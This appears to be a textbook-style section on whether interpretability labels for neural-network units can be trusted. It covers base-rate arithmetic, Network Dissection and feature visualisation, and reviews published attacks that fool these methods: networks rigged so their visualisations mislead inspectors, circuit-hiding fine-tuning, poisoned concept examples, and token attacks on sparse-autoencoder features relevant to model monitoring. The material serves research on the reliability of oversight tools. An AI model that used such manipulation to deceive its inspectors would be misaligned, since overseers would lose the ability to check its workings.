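A unit fires when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. How often a unit fires when a dog is present does not determine how likely a dog is to be present when the unit fires. Researchers often name units after objects, describing one as responding to plane wheels and another to a cat's face, and such names make it easy to confuse the two quantities. Readers who learn that a unit fires on pictures of dogs may conclude that it detects dogs, and that a picture probably contains a dog whenever the unit fires.

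### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Suppose that 1% of images contain a dog, and that a unit fires on 90% of those images and on 1% of all others. Among 10,000 images, 100 contain a dog, and the unit fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 99 of the other 9,900. A dog is therefore present in 90 of the 189 images on which the unit fires, or 48%. With D for "a dog is present" and F for "the unit fires", Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

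$$P(D\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F\mid D)\,P(D)+P(F\mid\text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.01\times0.99}\approx0.48.$$

The unit's firing is strong evidence of a dog, since it raises the probability from 1% to 48%, but the image is still slightly more likely not to contain one. If half of the images contained a dog, a dog would be present 99% of the times the unit fired.

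Suppose that an attacker can make the unit fire on 90% of images, whether or not they contain a dog. The probability of a dog then stays at 1% after the unit fires, so the firing gives no information about whether a dog is present. Altering even one in 100 of the images without dogs still lowers the probability of a dog after the unit fires from 48% to 32%, and altering one in ten lowers it to 8%. An attacker who could also stop the unit from firing on pictures of dogs could make its firing evidence against a dog.

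### Labels from the strongest images

The simplest way to label a unit is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version in which people inspected the 60 strongest images for each unit. The unit counted as an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing.

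Gale and colleagues checked such labels against 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, about 720 for each of the 1,000 categories. The 60 images that activate a unit most strongly can therefore include only about 8% of an average category, and a unit could get a perfect score without responding to the rest.

Another popular measure compares a unit's mean activation on one category, μ_A, with its mean on everything else, μ_other:

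$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\text{other}}}.$$

This score can also mislead. For example, a unit might output 10 on one in ten images of lamps and on one in 1,000 other images, and 0 otherwise. Its mean output is 1 on lamps and 0.01 on other images, which gives a score of 0.98 out of 1. Yet it misses 90% of lamps, and if one image in 1,000 shows a lamp, only 9% of the images that activate the unit contain one.

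Gale and colleagues examined more than 5,000 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers. Even the most selective units failed to respond to many images of their category, responded to many images of other categories, or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had called object detectors. These errors may come partly from scoring units against the network's own categories, since a unit that responded perfectly to wheels would look like a poor detector of any one type of vehicle.

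A network can classify well even if no single unit is a good detector, because evidence from several units adds up. If three units are each five times as likely to fire on a dog as on anything else, and their errors are independent, then all three are 125 times as likely to fire together on a dog, compared with only 90 times for the invented dog unit above. A perturbation breaks the independence because it can change the activations of all three units at once.

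### Labels from overlapping regions

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a more systematic method, which relies on a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of over a thousand concepts, such as colours, textures and objects. For each unit, the method keeps the positions with the strongest activations, enlarges this map to the size of the image, and compares it with the region marked for each concept. The score is the "intersection over union":

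$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one region}}.$$

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes a version in which the map contains the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, and the unit counts as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

The 0.04 threshold is low, but well above chance. If the unit's active region and the concept's region are equally large, they score 0.04 when they share less than 8% of their area, so more than 92% of the places where the unit fires can lie outside the concept. But two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025, and the threshold is 16 times that. The unit's map is also so small that even a unit that fires only inside a concept covering 5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1. Passing the test shows a real association between the unit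 and the concept, but not how often the unit is right.

A unit's label also has to come from the list of concepts. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that isn't on the list. A texture that predicts an image's class but has no name, like those in the section on non-robust features, could never appear as a label.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions. The labelling methods above test only the first condition, and testing the second requires interventions like the channel swaps described earlier. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human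 concepts and some non-human ones, but that single units often respond only weakly to their supposed concept and don't play its role in the network's predictions.

### Pictures made to excite a unit

Instead of searching for images that excite a unit, one can make them by feature visualisation, which the previous section introduced. In symbols, it solves

$$x^\star=\arg\max_x\ \sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j;x),$$

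where a_k(i, j; x) is the output of channel k at position (i, j) for the image x. This is the same kind of search as an adversarial attack, with a hidden unit as its target instead of a label.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that researchers use optimisation because it can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause in photographs. Without constraints, however, fine, meaningless patterns dominate the optimised image, although some of what the unit responds to in photographs also appears if the search runs long enough.

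Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why changing an image to activate a filter produces structured noise, but they think strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause. With a 3 by 3 filter and a stride of 2, each pixel away from the borders falls under four, two or one of the filter's positions. The gradient at a pixel adds up the contributions from these positions, so it tends to be stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular grid. Changing the image along this gradient adds a fine checkerboard pattern to it. Olah and colleagues regard such patterns as closely related to adversarial examples.

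To get readable pictures, researchers add constraints:

| Constraint | How it works | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on high frequencies | Discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step | Responses to fine textures and sharp edges |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step | Responses that depend on exact pixel positions |
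| Preconditioning | Changes the direction of the steps so that fine patterns form more slowly | Patterns that need more steps to appear |
| Learned model of natural images | Searches only among images that resemble photographs | Responses to anything unlike a photograph |

Using a model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which details come from that model and which from the network under study.

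These constraints are reasonable for learning how a unit behaves on photographs, but they remove the patterns that matter for structured noise. A clean picture of a dog's face shows what activates a unit among fairly natural-looking images, but the same unit may respond just as strongly to a faint grid. Adversarially trained networks need fewer such constraints, as described in the previous section.

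Even a readable picture can suggest the wrong label for a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the simple method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several different images that excite the unit, some had no eyes, but all had fur. A photograph of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur also excited it. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single label would fit it.

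### Units that follow the network's answer

A filter's label might be right for ordinary photographs but wrong for perturbed ones. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using perturbations that had to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. Each version was aimed at one of the ten labels that the networks ranked least likely. For every unit, they then compared the 1% of photographs that activated it most with the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

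The photographs that most activated unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 showed birds' heads. The adversarial images that most activated it showed various objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. The unit did not respond to adversarial images that contained real birds. This is the worst case in the arithmetic above, in which an attacker activates the unit when the object is absent and suppresses it when the object is present.

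When a unit seemed to detect more specific objects in photographs, the adversarial images that activated it most strongly were less likely to contain those objects, and the network was more likely to label the images as those objects. Dong and colleagues conclude that the units respond to patches that distinguish one output class from another, rather than truly detecting objects.

Some of this follows from how the attack works. To make the network answer "bird", an attack has to raise the score for "bird", which means changing the units that feed into that score. A late unit that helps to produce the answer "bird" would therefore respond to a successful attack even if it had detected birds accurately in every ordinary photograph. The experiment shows that such a unit follows the network's answer when the answer doesn't match the object in the image, but it doesn't show how the unit behaves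 when they match.

Dong and colleagues also retrained the networks on adversarial images, penalizing any difference between the last convolutional layer's responses to a photograph and to its perturbed version. The photographs and adversarial images that activated each unit most strongly then showed similar objects. Accuracy on the adversarial set rose from below 1% to between 41% and 46%, but they had made those images to fool the original networks. Under a one-step attack with a perturbation limit of 5/255, the retrained networks' accuracy was only 4% to 10%, so their units may be no more trustworthy than the original ones against an attacker who targets the new weights.

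### Changing the network instead of the image

An attacker who perturbs an image doesn't change the network, so a unit's label remains as accurate for ordinary photographs as before. But someone who controls the network can alter its weights so that the labelling method gives a false result, while the network still handles ordinary photographs the same way. A regulator inspecting a company's network would have to worry about this even if nobody tampered with an image.

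In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a network. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during feature visualisation. Then they wired up a new unit A, which in effect computes

$$A=\operatorname{ReLU}(D-kE)+\operatorname{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),$$

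with k a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

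A second trick needs no classifier. Visualisation drives units to much higher activations than photographs do, so one can add filters that are inactive on photographs and become active only at those higher levels. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

Because few people will ever face a network rigged in this way, Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. If a visualisation, a picture made to excite the "cat" output, shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat does. They measured the similarity by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first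 two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The low scores in the middle layers are the more serious problem, because other researchers had found units for parts of objects there. Those in the earliest layers could reflect differences in fine detail, which also separate a drawing of a cat from a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what we can learn from feature visualisations. If we know only which images give a unit its highest and lowest outputs, f_max and f_min, we can predict its output on any other image to within (f_max − f_min)/2 by guessing the midpoint. For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extreme images and very different outputs elsewhere. The theorem only rules out a better guarantee, so visualisations could still be informative about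 the networks that training produces. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

An attacker can also manipulate the results of checking against real photographs, which is the natural safeguard. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, fine-tuned networks with a two-part loss. One part keeps the outputs close to the originals, and the other raises the activations of a whole layer for a few chosen images and everything near them. In AlexNet, the same photographs ended up activating most of the layer's channels most strongly, and the synthetic pictures for those channels were similar. In the last convolutional layer, the ranking of images by activation had otherwise changed little, so the labels changed much more than the behaviour they were supposed to describe.

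This attack, ProxPulse, left circuits largely intact. A circuit is a small part of the network that roughly reproduces one unit's output. Researchers find it by scoring every filter kernel and discarding those with low scores. A kernel's score is the average of |w · ∂f/∂w| over its weights w, where f is the unit's output. Nanfack and colleagues then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, which preserves the unit's visualisation but moves the most important kernels down the ranking. It changed the circuits, so an analyst who follows the connections between units can also be misled.

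### Changing the examples that define a concept

Other methods look for a concept in a whole layer. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with unrelated pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer, and the direction v that it finds stands for the concept. The influence of the concept on class k for an image x is

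$$S=\nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v,$$

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h_k the score that the rest of the network computes from them. If S is positive on average for pictures of zebras, then the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations become more stripe-like.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked only the example pictures used to represent a concept. They perturbed each image in sets of 40 striped images, within a limit of 8/255, so that its activations moved towards the average for unrelated photographs. Stripes then no longer seemed to matter for classifying zebras, although the network and the zebra pictures the user wanted to explain were unchanged. With a different target, the attack could make corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs. The size of the effect varied with the concept, the class and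 the layer.

Perturbations computed for InceptionV1 also hid the importance of stripes to a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, so the attacker doesn't need access to the user's network. The same pictures distorted the results of a version of feature visualisation that steers the image towards a concept. The distance between visualisations was 0.26 for two clean sets of examples and more than 1.3 when the attacker had perturbed one of the sets. A few dozen pictures can determine the explanation for thousands of images, so whoever assembles them has a lot of influence over that explanation.

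### Do sparse autoencoder labels hold up?

Much of the recent work on naming features uses sparse autoencoders, introduced in the section on superposition. Their units tend to be easier to label than a network's own. The most detailed test of whether the labels survive small changes to the input used language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in short texts of mostly 5 to 30 tokens, and compared which autoencoder units were most active before and after.

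A well-chosen token left only about 20% to 30% of the original units among the most active. It could also nearly double the overlap between the text's most active units and those for an unrelated text. Attacks on individual units could switch more than 60% of the selected units, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off. The attacks consistently failed only at turning on the units that had been least active for a text, many of which probably never activate at all.

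Changing one token in ten is a large edit compared with shifting a photograph by a few brightness levels, and it can alter what a sentence is about. Li and colleagues therefore trained simple linear classifiers on the language model's activations to recognise broad topics, such as whether a text is about business. After the attack, the classifiers' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. The language model evidently still represented the topic, even though the autoencoder's description had changed. This doesn't show that the linear classifiers are robust, because the attack targeted the autoencoder and a broad topic can survive the loss of many details.

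The result for synonyms is more worrying for everyday use because the replacements weren't meant to cause trouble. When one word was replaced with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the most active units stayed among the most active. But no such replacement switched any of the individual units that Li and colleagues had selected. A single label may therefore be fairly stable in ordinary use even when the full list of active units isn't.

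There is less evidence on images. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares autoencoder units in a CLIP image encoder across 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images, with perturbations limited to 0.02 (about 5/255), and presents this as an initial exploration. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still treats the robustness of these representations as an open question. For language models, Li and colleagues conclude that autoencoder labels may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers can first filter out the unreliable ones.

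### Artefacts

If a unit labelled "bird" fires on a perturbed photograph of a bus, it may have picked up noise, or it may have found something real that people can't see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests a third possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Some of these responses may be artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records it.

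His simplest example is a lens flare, which carries information about the light source's position and brightness even though there is no glowing disc in the scene. In his other example, sunlight flickering through one forest on his cycling route in Germany reliably gave him a visual migraine, and he had these migraines nowhere else in the country. The jagged shimmer in his vision therefore predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

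Buckner's main point about artefacts is that they are dangerous while we don't know how they arise, and can be useful evidence once we do. Aliasing is a good example. When a network skips pixels, aliasing turns a fine wave into a coarse one that isn't in the photograph but isn't random either. Someone who doesn't know the stride will conclude that the picture contains broad stripes, when knowing it would let them list the few waves that could have produced the coarse one.

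Buckner proposes several ways to tell artefacts from real features. Researchers could work out which designs and settings produce which patterns, and check whether very different methods find the same one. They could also intervene. For example, medicine might relieve a migraine and remove the shimmer it adds to someone's view of a forest, but leave the trees unchanged, which would show that the shimmer was not part of the forest. Buckner admits that this test may be too strict for some sciences. He adds that what counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

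### Could the network be right?

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, questions whether a network's answers to adversarial images are mistakes at all. One of his arguments concerns images of nothing in particular, such as the evolved patterns whose labels people could often guess. An inkblot can resemble a duck without appearing to be one. People can draw this distinction, and can also refuse to answer, but a classifier has to pick one of its labels. Its answer "baseball" may therefore be a correct judgement of what the pattern resembles.

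His other argument relies on the experiments with non-robust features. If faint patterns predict labels in ordinary photographs, then a network that uses them may be detecting something that people miss, and it would be biased to call this an error just because people don't do it. He also warns against holding networks to a standard that brains don't meet. When researchers used a similar method to make images that excite single neurons in a monkey, the images looked just as strange.

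The first argument is persuasive for images that depict nothing, but it doesn't apply to a perturbed photograph of a cat. There was a cat in front of the camera, and changing the pixels later doesn't alter that. Buckner writes that adversarial images usually have no ground truth about what they really depict, but a photograph does have one, at least if the question is what the camera recorded.

The second argument confuses the presence of a pattern typical of dogs with the presence of a dog. The network may be right that the pattern is in the pixels, since the attacker put it there, but it is still wrong that the picture shows a dog. The pattern was good evidence because, in ordinary photographs, it occurred more often with dogs than without them. Once an attacker can add it to any image, that connection no longer holds.

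### Reliable on which images?

A detector can be reliable on natural images without being reliable against an adversary, and this is a good reply to most of the attacks in this section. Hit rates and false-alarm rates are averages over some set of images. A biologist who uses the dog unit to sort pictures from a forest camera can measure both rates on similar pictures and apply Bayes' theorem. It doesn't matter that a perturbation could fool the unit, because nobody is trying to fool it. A company that uses the unit to block forbidden pictures can't reason this way, because the people trying to get forbidden pictures past it choose what to send.

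The reply only helps if somebody has measured the rates. A label based on the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly, or on a striking visualisation, doesn't provide them. Gale and colleagues measured the rates and found that they were often poor.

Natural and adversarial images are also less distinct than the reply implies. Fences, blinds and woven cloth put regular stripes into ordinary photographs, and the random Gabor and Perlin patterns described earlier changed many labels even though nobody had fitted them to a network. If such stripes raised the dog unit's false-alarm rate from 1% to 20%, a dog would be present only 4% of the times the unit fired on striped images. The 20% is invented, and none of the studies in this section measured the real rate. Measuring it would only require adding either stripes or random noise of equal size to pictures without dogs, and counting how often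 the unit fires in each case.
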